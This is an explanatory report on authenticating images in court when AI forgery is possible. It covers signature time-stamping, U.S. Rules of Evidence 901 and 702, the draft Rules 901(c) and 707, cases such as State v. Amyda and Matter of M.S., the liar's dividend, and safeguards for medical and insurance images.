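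Replacing a broken signature algorithm protects new images but not those already signed with it. Suppose a hospital signs a scan in 2026 and somebody breaks the algorithm in 2031. A forger could then alter the scan and produce a signature that looks as if the hospital had made it in 2026. Both the genuine and forged signatures would pass the check, so nobody could tell from the signatures alone which scan was real.

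The remedy is to prove that the signature existed before its signing method was broken. For example, in 2028 the hospital could hash the scan, its signature and its certificate together, then have an authority time-stamp the hash using a newer method. Someone checking the scan in 2045 could verify that time-stamp and confirm that all three existed in 2028. They could then accept the old signature, because nobody could forge it in 2028. The hospital must add another time-stamp before the newer method weakens too. C2PA provides for later time-stamps as "proof of existence".

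New methods can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no working system uses. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the ability to switch algorithms is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them. For a hospital, that means scanners and archives with signing software that engineers can update, which is a demanding requirement for machines that stay in use for many years.

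Renewal also depends on knowing when the old method stopped being safe. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they found have always existed, so another group could have discovered them earlier and kept them secret. An archive that renews its signatures in 2027 can prove what its files contained in 2027, but for earlier years it still needs other evidence, such as access logs or a copy stored elsewhere.

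## What must a party show before a court admits a disputed image?

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for authentication in U.S. federal courts, and most states have a similar rule. Rule 901(a) requires the proponent to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims. A lawyer who offers a photograph as a picture of her client's arm on the night of a fight needs evidence for that description, but she does not have to rule out every other explanation, such as an edit.

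The standard is low because the judge does not decide whether the photograph is genuine. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court read the same phrase in a neighbouring rule as requiring the judge to ask only whether a reasonable jury could find the fact more likely than not. Suppose the client swears that the photograph shows her arm, and the judge thinks there is only a 30% chance that she is telling the truth. A reasonable juror could still believe her, so the judge lets the jury see the photograph and decide how far to trust it. Congress enacted these rules in 1975, when altering a photograph convincingly took a darkroom and considerable skill.

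### The usual ways to authenticate a picture

Most photographs reach a jury through a witness. Anyone who saw a bruised arm can testify that a picture shows it fairly, even if someone else took the picture. This method depends on memory, so a friend who saw the bruise two years ago could honestly vouch for a picture that had been edited to darken it.

A proponent can also rely on distinctive features of the picture and the circumstances around it. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa case in which police never found the device that recorded a video of a sexual assault. The state's supreme court held that the victim's testimony was enough, because she recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Such details are good evidence that a picture was not wholly invented, but weaker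 evidence that it was not edited. If someone used inpainting to add a cut to a woman's arm in a photo, she would still recognise her tattoo and kitchen, but that would not show whether the cut was real.

Some pictures show things that nobody saw, such as the inside of a chest or an empty car park at night. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the proponent can authenticate such a picture by describing the process that made it and showing that the process produces accurate results. A radiographer might testify that the scanner was working properly and that the hospital's image archive (PACS) filed the scan under the right patient.

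Rule 902 lists items that need no live witness to authenticate them, and two additions from 2017 concern digital files. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate records. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify copied data after checking it by a method of digital identification, usually a hash. A police examiner can hash the photograph on a seized phone, hash the copy that prosecutors will offer, and certify that the two match. The certificate shows that the copy is identical to the file on the phone, but the hashes would also match if the phone's owner had edited the photograph before the police seized the phone.

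A court can admit hospital records under Rule 803(6), an exception to the ban on hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what it asserts. The exception covers records that somebody with knowledge made at or near the time of the events they describe, if the organisation made and kept such records as a regular practice. Rule 902(11) lets the hospital's records custodian certify those facts instead of testifying. The custodian knows how the hospital keeps its scans but not whether somebody changed a particular one, so an honest certificate could accompany a scan from which an intruder had removed a nodule. An opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the method of preparing it makes it untrustworthy.

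### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Rule 104 divides the work between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge alone decides most questions about admissibility, and the proponent must prove the necessary facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. The judge may consider material that the jury could not see, including hearsay. Courts treat authenticity under Rule 104(b), where the judge only checks that a reasonable jury could find the image authentic, then leaves the question to the jury.

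Expert evidence must meet the stricter test in Rule 702. The proponent must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. The rule's drafters added this standard to its text in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to juries.

| Question | What the judge asks | Who has the last word |
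|---|---|---|
| Is the picture authentic? (Rule 901(a)) | Could a reasonable jury find that it is? | The jury |
| Is the expert's method reliable? (Rule 702) | Is it more likely than not reliable? | The judge on admission, the jury on weight |
| Is the picture too prejudicial? (Rule 403) | Does the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweigh its value as proof? | The judge |
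| Did somebody fabricate it with generative AI? (draft Rule 901(c)) | Once the opponent has shown enough, is it more likely than not authentic? | The judge on admission, the jury on weight |

Rule 901 is easier to satisfy than Rule 702, which favours whoever offers the picture. A claimant can get a photograph before the jury with one sentence of testimony. An opponent who wants a forensic examiner to explain why it looks altered must first show that the examiner's method is reliable. If the examiner relied on detection software, the judge may ask for its error rate on pictures like this one, which nobody can supply when the editing software is unknown. The judge may then exclude the examiner's testimony but still admit the photograph.

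In May 2026 the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing amendments to Rule 104 for public comment. One would state in Rule 104(a) that the preponderance standard applies unless another rule provides otherwise. Rule 901(a) does, so the low standard for photographs would remain.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began studying AI in 2023 and has a working draft of Rule 901(c), a new subdivision that would raise the standard for some disputed items. Furman, the committee's chair, set out the text in May in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

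The draft applies when a party claims that somebody used generative AI to fabricate an item "in whole or in part", so it covers edited photographs as well as fully synthetic ones. The party challenging the item must first present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication, so calling a picture a deepfake would not be enough. The party offering photographs would not have to prove in advance that every one is genuine.

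If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. (Furman's summary of the draft puts this burden on the opponent at one point, but the rule text and the committee's note put it on the proponent.) According to the note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at this stage, because the witness may sincerely mistake a fake for a real image. If the proponent meets the burden, the jury sees the picture, and the opponent may still argue that it is fake. Courts already handle disputed confessions this way. The judge rules on coercion first, and a defendant who loses can raise it again at trial.

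An opponent would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from this requirement because they don't like to reveal their strategy. The committee simplified the wording so that notice goes to all other parties. It decided not to require written notice because a lawyer could raise the matter at a pretrial conference.

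The draft defines generative AI as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content such as images, video, audio and text. The committee took the wording from a 2023 executive order. According to the minutes, one member could not tell what the definition was meant to cover, and noted that generative AI can also turn genuine content into something else. With medical and insurance images, that kind of editing is a more likely problem than wholly synthetic content.

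Limiting the rule to generative AI would treat similar forgeries differently. A claimant who faked a cut on his arm by manually pasting in part of another photograph would fall under Rule 901(a), while one who typed a request into an image editor could face the stricter draft rule. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts for the committee as its reporter, defended the limit by arguing that older kinds of fakes are much easier to detect. Furman suggested covering every kind of fakery, which would remove the need for a definition, but Capra objected that this would disturb settled law, including the rules courts have developed for social media posts. The draft also leaves "fabricated" undefined, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers a photograph that was only sharpened with an AI tool.

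### One wound photograph under both rules

Suppose a man sues a nightclub, claiming its doorman cut his forearm with a broken bottle. He offers a photograph of a deep cut. The file is a JPEG he emailed to his lawyer, and he has since sold the phone. The club believes he had only a graze and used an AI editor to make it look deeper.

Under the current rule, the man authenticates the photograph by testifying that it shows his arm as it looked that night, because a reasonable jury could believe him. The club can object that the emailed file is only a copy, since Rule 1003 lets courts refuse a duplicate when there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. It can also ask the judge to exclude the photograph as unfairly prejudicial, but the prejudice must substantially outweigh the photograph's value as evidence. If both objections fail, the club has to persuade the jury, perhaps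 with a hospital triage note, written two hours after the incident, that records a two-centimetre graze and no stitches.

Under the draft, the same triage note could keep the photograph from the jury. The club gives notice before trial that it will challenge the photograph. It offers the note, points out that the original file is missing, and produces evidence that the man uploaded a photograph of his arm to an image editor the next morning. A reasonable person could infer fabrication from these facts, so the man must then show that the photograph is authentic, and his own testimony will probably not be enough.

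He might recover the picture from a cloud backup, with a record showing that it arrived at 1 a.m., before the alleged edit. A surgeon might testify that the scar on his arm matches a deep cut. Either would give him a good chance of persuading the judge to admit the photograph, though the club could still repeat its case to the jury. If he has neither and the judge is undecided, the photograph stays out, because he has not met the "more likely than not" standard. He can still describe the wound to the jury and call anyone who saw it.

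Under the draft, courts would therefore exclude some honest people's photographs. A court could exclude a genuine picture from somebody who changed phones and kept no backup because a rushed nurse wrote a careless note. It would exclude a dishonest claimant's forgery for the same reasons, which is the committee's purpose. The club could not trigger the inquiry just by arguing that anyone can now fake a wound. If it had no evidence about this particular photograph, the judge would apply Rule 901(a) as now.

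How often opponents would trigger the inquiry depends on what counts as "sufficient to support a finding", the same low standard that a proponent meets today with one witness. At the May meeting, Furman said that a defendant might meet it easily, such as with a sworn statement that he was not the person in a video. Capra replied that a judge would still have to find the evidence sufficient. If a sworn statement is enough, the doorman could swear that he saw the man's arm that night and it had no cut. Many ordinary disputes about what happened would then become hearings about AI.

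### Two rival proposals

Rebecca Delfino of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles argues for a larger change in *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0* (2025). She contends that Rule 901 does not explicitly address AI-generated falsifications, and she wants judges instead of juries to decide whether evidence is authentic. She told Law360 (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*) that studies are beginning to show that jurors cannot really detect deepfakes, and that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand".

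The committee's draft goes part of the way toward Delfino's proposal. The judge would decide authenticity before the jury saw the item, but only after the opponent had made its showing, and the jury could still disagree. Judges have no obvious advantage in spotting a fake by eye, but they can consider evidence that a jury cannot hear, and they gain experience from one case to the next. One objection to Delfino's proposal is that the authenticity of a photograph can be most of the dispute. In the nightclub case, a judge who ruled conclusively on the picture would come close to deciding whether the man was badly hurt, which is a question for the jury.

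Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who teaches at Duke University, and Maura Grossman, the professor who co-directs the Canadian detection project, proposed a different Rule 901(c). *The End of Reality* (2025), from NAPCO, an association of court leaders, reports that the committee considered it on 8 November 2024. Under the proposal, once an opponent had made a showing of fabrication or alteration, the proponent could use the item only if its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. ComplexDiscovery's *Courts at the Crossroads* contrasts this with the existing Rule 403, under which a judge excludes evidence only if the prejudice *substantially* outweighs the value. A close balance therefore favours admitting the picture under the current test but excluding it under Grimm and Grossman's.

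Their test lets the judge consider how much damage a picture could do. A photograph of a wound that might inflame a jury would need stronger support than one of a scratched door. But a picture's value as proof depends on whether it is genuine. If the judge thinks the wound photograph is probably fake, it has little value, and if the judge thinks it is probably real, showing it to the jury is not very unfair. The balancing therefore leads back to authenticity, which the judge must address directly under the committee's draft.

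### Whether to act before more cases appear

The committee decided in May that it had too few cases to justify amending Rule 901 for now. It relied partly on a survey of federal trial judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, which had a 45% response rate. Of the 931 judges who responded, 15 (1.6%) reported a challenge to evidence as a deepfake. Among those who had not faced such a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering one, as the draft does, and a narrow majority favoured amending the rules.

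The survey counted challenges, so it could overstate or understate the number of fakes. Some of the 15 challenges may have been false claims about genuine recordings, and a fake that nobody questioned would not appear at all. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) makes this criticism and describes a Texas case that shows how a fabrication can go unrecorded. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which prosecutors used to help obtain an indictment of another person. The government later had the case dismissed, and no judge ruled on the material's authenticity. The fabrication became public when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice, and the committee learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

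Fabricated images may also be more common outside federal courts. Brinsa reports that a Virginia state judge called family cases a hotbed for them, and the best-documented American example, *Mendones*, came from a California state court. Furman acknowledged that the problem may appear first in state courts, but noted that many states model their rules on the federal ones. The Justice Department has been preparing a survey of administrative law judges, who hear claims for disability and veterans' benefits. The department's official told the committee that claimants might use AI, or simply Microsoft Word, to create false reports and results. Many people in these cases have no lawyer, and the cases involve a great deal of medical paperwork.

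Other objections to the draft would remain even if more cases appeared. Several members thought judges could manage AI fakes as they have long managed forged signatures and doctored photographs. Presenting fabricated evidence is also a crime, which deters some people. Shapiro argued that a special rule might encourage lawyers to raise deepfake claims, delaying trials and forcing the government to hire experts routinely. Furman agreed that courts had handled forgeries well, but thought AI fakes differed because they are easy to make, hard to detect and, as video or sound, unusually persuasive to jurors.

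Shapiro also identified a difficulty in the draft itself. If fakes become undetectable, no opponent could make the showing that triggers the higher standard, and the rule would catch only clumsy forgeries. Capra answered that evidence can come from outside the picture, such as the device on which it originated. In a memo of 15 September 2026, he proposed listing in the committee's note eight facts that could support a challenge:

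- missing or anomalous metadata;
- inconsistent timestamps;
- unexplained edits or compression artefacts;
- a derivative file offered without the native one;
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave somebody an opportunity to tamper;
- audio and synchronisation glitches;
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools;
- independent evidence that contradicts the item.

Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight entries concern anything a person could see or hear in the item. The list fits *Mendones*, where the strongest evidence came from outside the suspect videos. Some entries would be weak evidence alone, since messaging apps strip metadata from genuine photographs and many people use generative AI for reasons unconnected with a lawsuit. A judge who accepted missing metadata alone would let opponents challenge almost any picture that had passed through a phone. A contradictory medical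 record is much stronger because it gives a reason to doubt the particular wound shown.

### The October 2026 meeting and the rule's status

The committee invited outside experts to its Boston meeting on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. She added that each company has its own watermark, so there is no universal way to verify content. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Brinsa points out that both panelists have worked on content credentials or watermarks. That gives them expertise, but their companies also have an interest in courts relying on such records. Anderson's prediction is more pessimistic than the laboratory results for familiar editors, but the difference matters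 little to a court that does not know which editor someone used.

The panel also included a researcher from the standards institute NIST, a forensic expert witness, a litigation specialist from the federal defenders, and academic specialists such as Hany Farid. The draft had changed in one respect since May, and now excluded cases in which a party offers a deepfake to prove that it is one. Prosecutors in child exploitation cases sometimes do this, and Shapiro had worried that defendants would use the rule to keep such images out.

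The rule has not advanced since. The committee described Rule 901(c) in its May agenda as "prepared, but not approved" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) and has never published it for public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes the delay to concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, and describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The parent committee, which must approve any draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

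Furman told the May meeting that a draft rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. The committee chose to wait another year, so on the same timetable the earliest date is now December 2029.

### Draft Rule 707

Draft Rule 707 covers output that a party openly presents as AI-generated, such as a face-matching program's conclusion when the only witness is the officer who ran the program. Rule 702's reliability test may not apply without an expert, so a party could avoid the test by not calling one. The draft would require the party offering the output to show that it meets the same reliability standard, ordinarily through an expert, and to give the other side notice.

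The two drafts therefore deal with different disputes about images. If a claimant says his wound picture came straight from a camera and the insurer says AI altered it, the issue is authenticity and Rule 901(c) would apply. If a police officer testifies that an AI program made a blurry number plate readable and offers the result, nobody disputes that AI was involved. Rule 707 could apply if the result amounts to an expert opinion about what the plate said. The defence in *Puloka* did call an expert, so existing rules on expert evidence covered its video.

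Rule 707 has progressed further, but there is little agreement on it. The committee published a version in August 2025 and received 59 comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad, so the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence". In May, it decided not to publish the new version until it had heard from the experts.

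Evidence that passes Rule 707 would also meet the older requirement in Rule 901(b)(9) to show that a process produces accurate results, because Rule 707's reliability test is harder to pass. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses Professor Edward Imwinkelried's call to delete the older rule. Deleting it would affect many ordinary pictures, including footage from security cameras that nobody was watching.

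### State, Canadian and German rules

Some American states have acted on their own. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025, in force since that August, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without disclosing that fact. This check comes before Rule 901 applies, but it would not have stopped the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who represented themselves. The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed state versions of Rules 901 and 707 as "in draft" in January 2025.

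Canada's threshold is low, like the American one. Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act requires a party offering an electronic document to produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it purports to be. The Canadian Judicial Council, which brings together the country's senior judges, published guidance on synthetic media in 2026. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the guidance creates no new law and does not bind courts. It directs judges to familiar tools, including authentication, reliability, chain of custody and cross-examination. The mere existence of the technology should not decide a claim that a picture is synthetic, and the judge should look to the rest of the evidence.

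German civil courts have no jury to protect and no equivalent of Rule 901's threshold. Under Section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, judges decide by their own free conviction, on all the evidence, whether a factual claim is true. The judge who first sees the nightclub photograph also weighs it against the triage note, so the American distinction between admitting a picture and believing it matters much less.

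Under eIDAS, a European Union regulation on electronic identification, German courts must presume that data carrying an organisation's qualified electronic seal are intact and come from that organisation. A qualified time-stamp creates a similar presumption about the date and time. These provisions have applied since 2016. If a hospital sealed its scans this way, an opponent would have to rebut the presumption. An ordinary content credential from a camera does not create the presumption, because a qualified seal requires a certificate from a specially supervised provider and a certified device to hold the signing key.

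## What happens when genuine evidence is called fake?

The deepfake defence is the claim that genuine evidence was made by AI. It requires no forgery and very little effort. In 2023 it came up in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla crashed in California while its Autopilot software was steering. His family wanted to question Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about claims he had made about the software on video. Tesla's lawyers answered that Musk did not remember the details and that famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. One of the videos showed him speaking in front of a conference audience. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any public figure disown what he had said on camera, and she tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

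In Canada, claims that real evidence is fake seem to have reached the courts before deepfakes did. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, quotes the litigator Emily Hazlett as saying that the few Canadian cases so far have typically been criminal ones in which someone claimed that credible evidence was fabricated. No reported Canadian civil ruling deals with an actual deepfake.

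### Why the defence gets stronger without any fakes

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the benefit to dishonest people a name, the "liar's dividend". A likelihood ratio shows where it comes from. Let $q$ be the chance that a picture like the disputed one would exist if the event really happened, and $f$ the chance that somebody would have forged one if it had not. The picture multiplies the odds that the event happened by

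$$\text{LR} = \frac{q}{f}$$

Suppose that $q$ is 50% and that the other evidence leads a juror to think there is a 20% chance that the event happened. If forging a picture takes a darkroom and great skill, $f$ might be 0.1%. The picture then multiplies the odds by 500, and the juror is more than 99% sure. If the juror thinks that $f$ has risen to 5%, the same unaltered picture multiplies the odds by only 10 and leaves the juror 71% sure, which is not enough to convict.

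The value of $f$ is a guess, and news about AI pushes it up. In July 2026 the image analyst Hany Farid said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he built to spot them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). But $f$ also depends on how many people are willing to frame somebody, and most people with an image editor on their phone would not do that. A juror who considers only what the software can do will set $f$ too high.

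### *State v. Amyda*

The Iowa Supreme Court addressed the defence on 9 October 2026, in the case of a woman who had received a video of somebody sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo in the video, and identified Max Amyda as the abuser. Police could neither find the recording device nor establish the file's history. Prosecutors charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse.

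Amyda asked the trial court to exclude the video, arguing first that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. The victim could do neither because she had been asleep. The trial court admitted the video, and the jury convicted Amyda. The supreme court unanimously affirmed, holding that Iowa's version of Rule 901 requires neither kind of witness and that the victim's recognition of the details was enough.

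The woman's testimony narrowed the list of possible forgers, though it did not directly prove the abuse. To fake this video, someone would have needed footage or pictures of her room, her body and Amyda's tattoo. A stranger with an image generator would have had none of these, but someone who knew both her and Amyda might have.

His second argument was about copies. Under the best-evidence rule, a party proving what a recording shows must generally produce the original. Iowa's Rule 5.1003 allows a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Amyda's lawyer said that modern AI raised such a question and pointed to well-known deepfakes. As Brown explains, the lawyer offered nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court held that speculation alone did not raise a genuine question.

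The court had good reason to discount the news reports. A lawyer can cite them against any video, genuine or fake, so they don't help distinguish the two. They can properly affect a juror's general caution, the $f$ in the formula, and the defence remained free to argue the point at trial. But if they were enough to exclude one video, they would be enough to exclude nearly all videos.

The ruling also fits the court's earlier treatment of copies. In *State v. Manning* (2025), the convenience-store chain QuikTrip sent a detective footage with the wrong time stamps, and by the time he noticed, he could no longer get the right footage. The prosecution instead used an officer's body-camera recording of the store's video. Manning objected on the same two grounds as Amyda, according to the opinion on the legal website FindLaw. The Iowa Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, but the supreme court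 reinstated the conviction.

### New York's stricter approach

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled the other way in February 2026, by four votes to three. In *Matter of M.S.*, a child-protection case, a Family Court had found that a mother failed to protect her daughter from abuse. The finding rested largely on recordings from a hacked security camera, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments*. An intermediate court had reasoned that doubts about the recordings affected only how much weight they deserved. The Court of Appeals held that the Family Court should not have admitted the recordings.

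The majority applied *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 precedent under which a party can authenticate a video through an eyewitness, the camera operator, or other testimony that it accurately shows what was in front of the camera. It was not enough that the clips matched a real place. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* reports the majority's view that deepfakes have made matching details to a witness's own observations a "more suspect form of authentication". The Iowa court accepted essentially this method eight months later.

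The two cases also differ in their facts. The New York majority relied on the bizarre way the clips came to light and the long gap between their creation and recovery, so its doubts concerned those clips rather than AI in general. In Amyda's case, a missing device and an unknown file history could also count as specific reasons for doubt. A lawyer would probably have had a better chance of excluding the *Amyda* video in New York.

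Some federal judges also want stronger proof that recordings are authentic. In *United States v. Belt*, a trial court had admitted home-security footage without testimony about the camera or its software. Police had received the footage from somebody connected to a potential suspect and had not checked it against the server. It had gaps of up to 22 minutes, and it did not show a car running over the victim or who was driving. In July 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case. In FindLaw's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, a judge who disagreed wrote that courts should now be "more stringent in considering foundation". The gaps could have come from ordinary deletion or a motion sensor, and they would have needed an explanation even before deepfakes.

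### The case for the objector

Suppose a man is charged with assault based on a photograph of his former partner's bruised face, and she added the bruise with an image editor. He has never had her phone. The police have a copy sent through a messaging app, which removed the metadata and recompressed the image. He can't afford an expert, who might find nothing anyway because detectors are unreliable when the editing tool is unknown. If the judge demands evidence of fakery before looking into his claim, his accuser has nearly everything he would need to provide it.

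She, by contrast, can authenticate the photograph by testifying that it shows her face. *Ensuring Digital Integrity* (Hruska, 2026) makes a similar complaint about electronic messages in Iowa, where a witness's testimony about their contents can be enough to admit them. It argues that Iowa courts should raise the standard because fabrication has become so easy. The present rule works well when the witness is honest and the doubt is about someone else, but it offers little protection when the witness is the forger.

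The Canadian rules have a comparable weakness, according to Kelly Friedman, a litigator whom Mach interviewed. Friedman points to the statutory presumption that an electronic record is sound if the system storing it was working properly, but a working phone can store a forged photo of a bruise just as accurately as a real one.

American federal courts can pay for an expert when a defendant cannot, but only if the judge finds the expert necessary. The man therefore needs a reason to doubt the photograph before he can hire the person who might find one. Even parties who can pay for an expert may not learn whether the evidence is genuine. In *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, a federal court in New York rejected an expert's report on allegedly AI-made or manipulated recordings because it was late, and the court never decided whether the recordings were genuine.

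### The reply

Jurors do not have to believe a photograph that the court admits. The man can testify that he never hit her, question her about the photograph in front of the jury and argue that she edited it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must still prove the assault beyond reasonable doubt. He has to supply evidence only if he asks the court to keep the photograph from the jury.

Most judges also say they would ask for less than the objection assumes. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports on the Federal Judicial Center's survey, in which 679 judges described the initial showing they would want.

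| What the judge would want from the challenger | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or a technical sign of fakery | 42% |
| A reasonable argument that goes beyond speculation | 35% |
| Expert evidence | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 3% |

The remaining answers included deciding case by case and putting more of the burden on the party offering the item. Some judges would accept indirect evidence, such as proof that the person in a picture had never been to the place it shows. The man in the example could look for a friend who saw his former partner without a bruise the next day, or for a picture she posted that week. These answers are mostly predictions. The few judges who had faced a deepfake challenge split almost evenly on whether they required an initial showing.

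The strongest part of the reply concerns victims. People who record their own crimes usually keep the recording device and can destroy it. If courts excluded a video whenever the phone was missing and someone mentioned deepfakes, abusers could suppress evidence by destroying their phones. The woman in *Amyda* had no more access to the original than a falsely accused defendant would have had.

Much of the conflict comes from treating access and exclusion as one question. A judge could order a party to hand over an original file or a phone on a fairly weak suspicion, and still require stronger evidence that the picture is fake before excluding it. That would help the man with the false bruise, because his accuser has the phone, but it would not have helped anyone in *Amyda*, where the police looked for the device and could not find it.

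### Do warnings make people distrust real pictures?

A jury that hears a weak deepfake claim may still believe it. In two online experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information did not help participants spot manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones.

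In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the effect of false denials in five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw text or video reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a story misinformation won politicians more support than apologising or staying silent, but this worked mostly for text reports and largely failed for video.

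The two results are compatible. A general warning can make people doubt whatever they see next, while a denial from someone with an obvious motive must overcome footage people have already watched. Both can occur in a trial. Neither experiment used jurors, who hear witnesses and cross-examination and then deliberate together. Both experiments also predate current image editors, so video may now be less persuasive.

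Some specialists reject a large share of genuine images once they know that fakes may be present, as Zhou's mammogram readers and the researchers who sorted Luo's laboratory images did. The experimenters had asked both groups to look for fakes, much as a lawyer asks a jury to do when raising the deepfake defence. A judge who lets a lawyer raise that defence without evidence therefore risks leading jurors to reject genuine images, as well as wasting time.

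### Proving that an image is fake

Prosecutors who accuse somebody of making a deepfake have the reverse problem of proving that content is fake. In 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. In *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, Sandle (2026) presents the verdict as an example of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated when synthetic media look almost real.

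The acquittal alone cannot show that this was the reason, because juries do not normally explain their verdicts. Prosecutions of this kind can also depend on whether the defendant made or shared the item, knew that it was fake and meant to cause harm. Doubt about any element of the offence requires an acquittal.

A prosecutor will probably still find it hard to prove that a picture is fake, since a detector's flag may add almost no evidence when the picture came from an unfamiliar editing tool. Better evidence would be the untouched original, records of the defendant's account with an image generator, or testimony from someone who saw the defendant make the picture.

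Uncertainty about images can thus help a guilty defendant claim that a genuine video of the crime may be fake, or that a fake the defendant made may be genuine. In a criminal trial, the defendant needs only to raise a reasonable doubt.

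## What can hospitals, insurers and police do to protect their images?

Most disputes about a picture end quickly if someone has kept the original, as the police in Westbrook had. Keeping it is mostly a matter of routine. The routine can fail when someone takes, sends, stores or relies on the picture, or shows it to a court, and each stage calls for different measures.

### Taking the picture

During capture, the photographer or the device can change a picture before an untouched version exists. For police, the cheapest measure is to ban generative tools for evidence photographs. The ban has to cover cameras as well as editing software, because some phones now generate detail when they zoom, and an officer photographing a distant number plate may unknowingly break the rule. A force can avoid this by issuing cameras or specifying which phone settings officers may use. There is a lack of good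 evidence that such bans work. They depend on staff recognising a generative tool, and the Westbrook department at first described ChatGPT as "a photoshop app".

Professional guidance doesn't yet give a clear rule on generative tools. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* (2015) accept any processing if the examiner keeps the original, works on a copy, presents the result as a processed image, and documents the steps well enough for a comparably trained person to extract comparable information. Many generative tools would fail the documentation test because a second run can produce different detail. But the guidelines predate these tools and do not mention them, and as of summer 2026 SWGDE's list of published documents had no title on generative AI. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, comes closer. It concerns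 facial recognition and notes that some tools add "artificial pixel information" to a picture.

Insurers can ask claimants to take pictures through the insurer's own app, which opens the phone's camera, refuses pictures from the gallery and sends the file straight to the insurer. This leaves little opportunity to edit the picture. A claimant could still photograph a doctored picture on a screen, so the insurer may also want several angles or a short video. The app doesn't help with stolen items or damage that the claimant has already repaired. It also excludes people without a suitable phone, who need another way to claim. Insurers have published little about how much fraud these apps prevent, so the argument for them rests mainly on how they work.

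### Sending it

A scan travels from the scanner to the archive, and later to workstations and other hospitals. If somebody changes it before it reaches the archive, the archive will store the false version as the original. Hospitals can prevent changes in transit by encrypting the connection and making each machine prove its identity to the other. The DICOM standard supports both measures but leaves them optional.

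Many medical imaging systems use neither encryption nor a login. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, searched the internet for machines that answer DICOM requests. They discarded 39% of the hits as decoys and other false results, which left 3,979 systems that accepted connections without either protection. The researchers sent only a harmless test message and never opened a patient's record, so they inferred, but did not demonstrate, that outsiders could read or replace images. They could link only five addresses to hospitals, along with several clinics, and the owners of most systems are hard to identify. An earlier survey of 3,806 exposed servers found more than 16 million personal records, so exposed systems cannot all be test machines.

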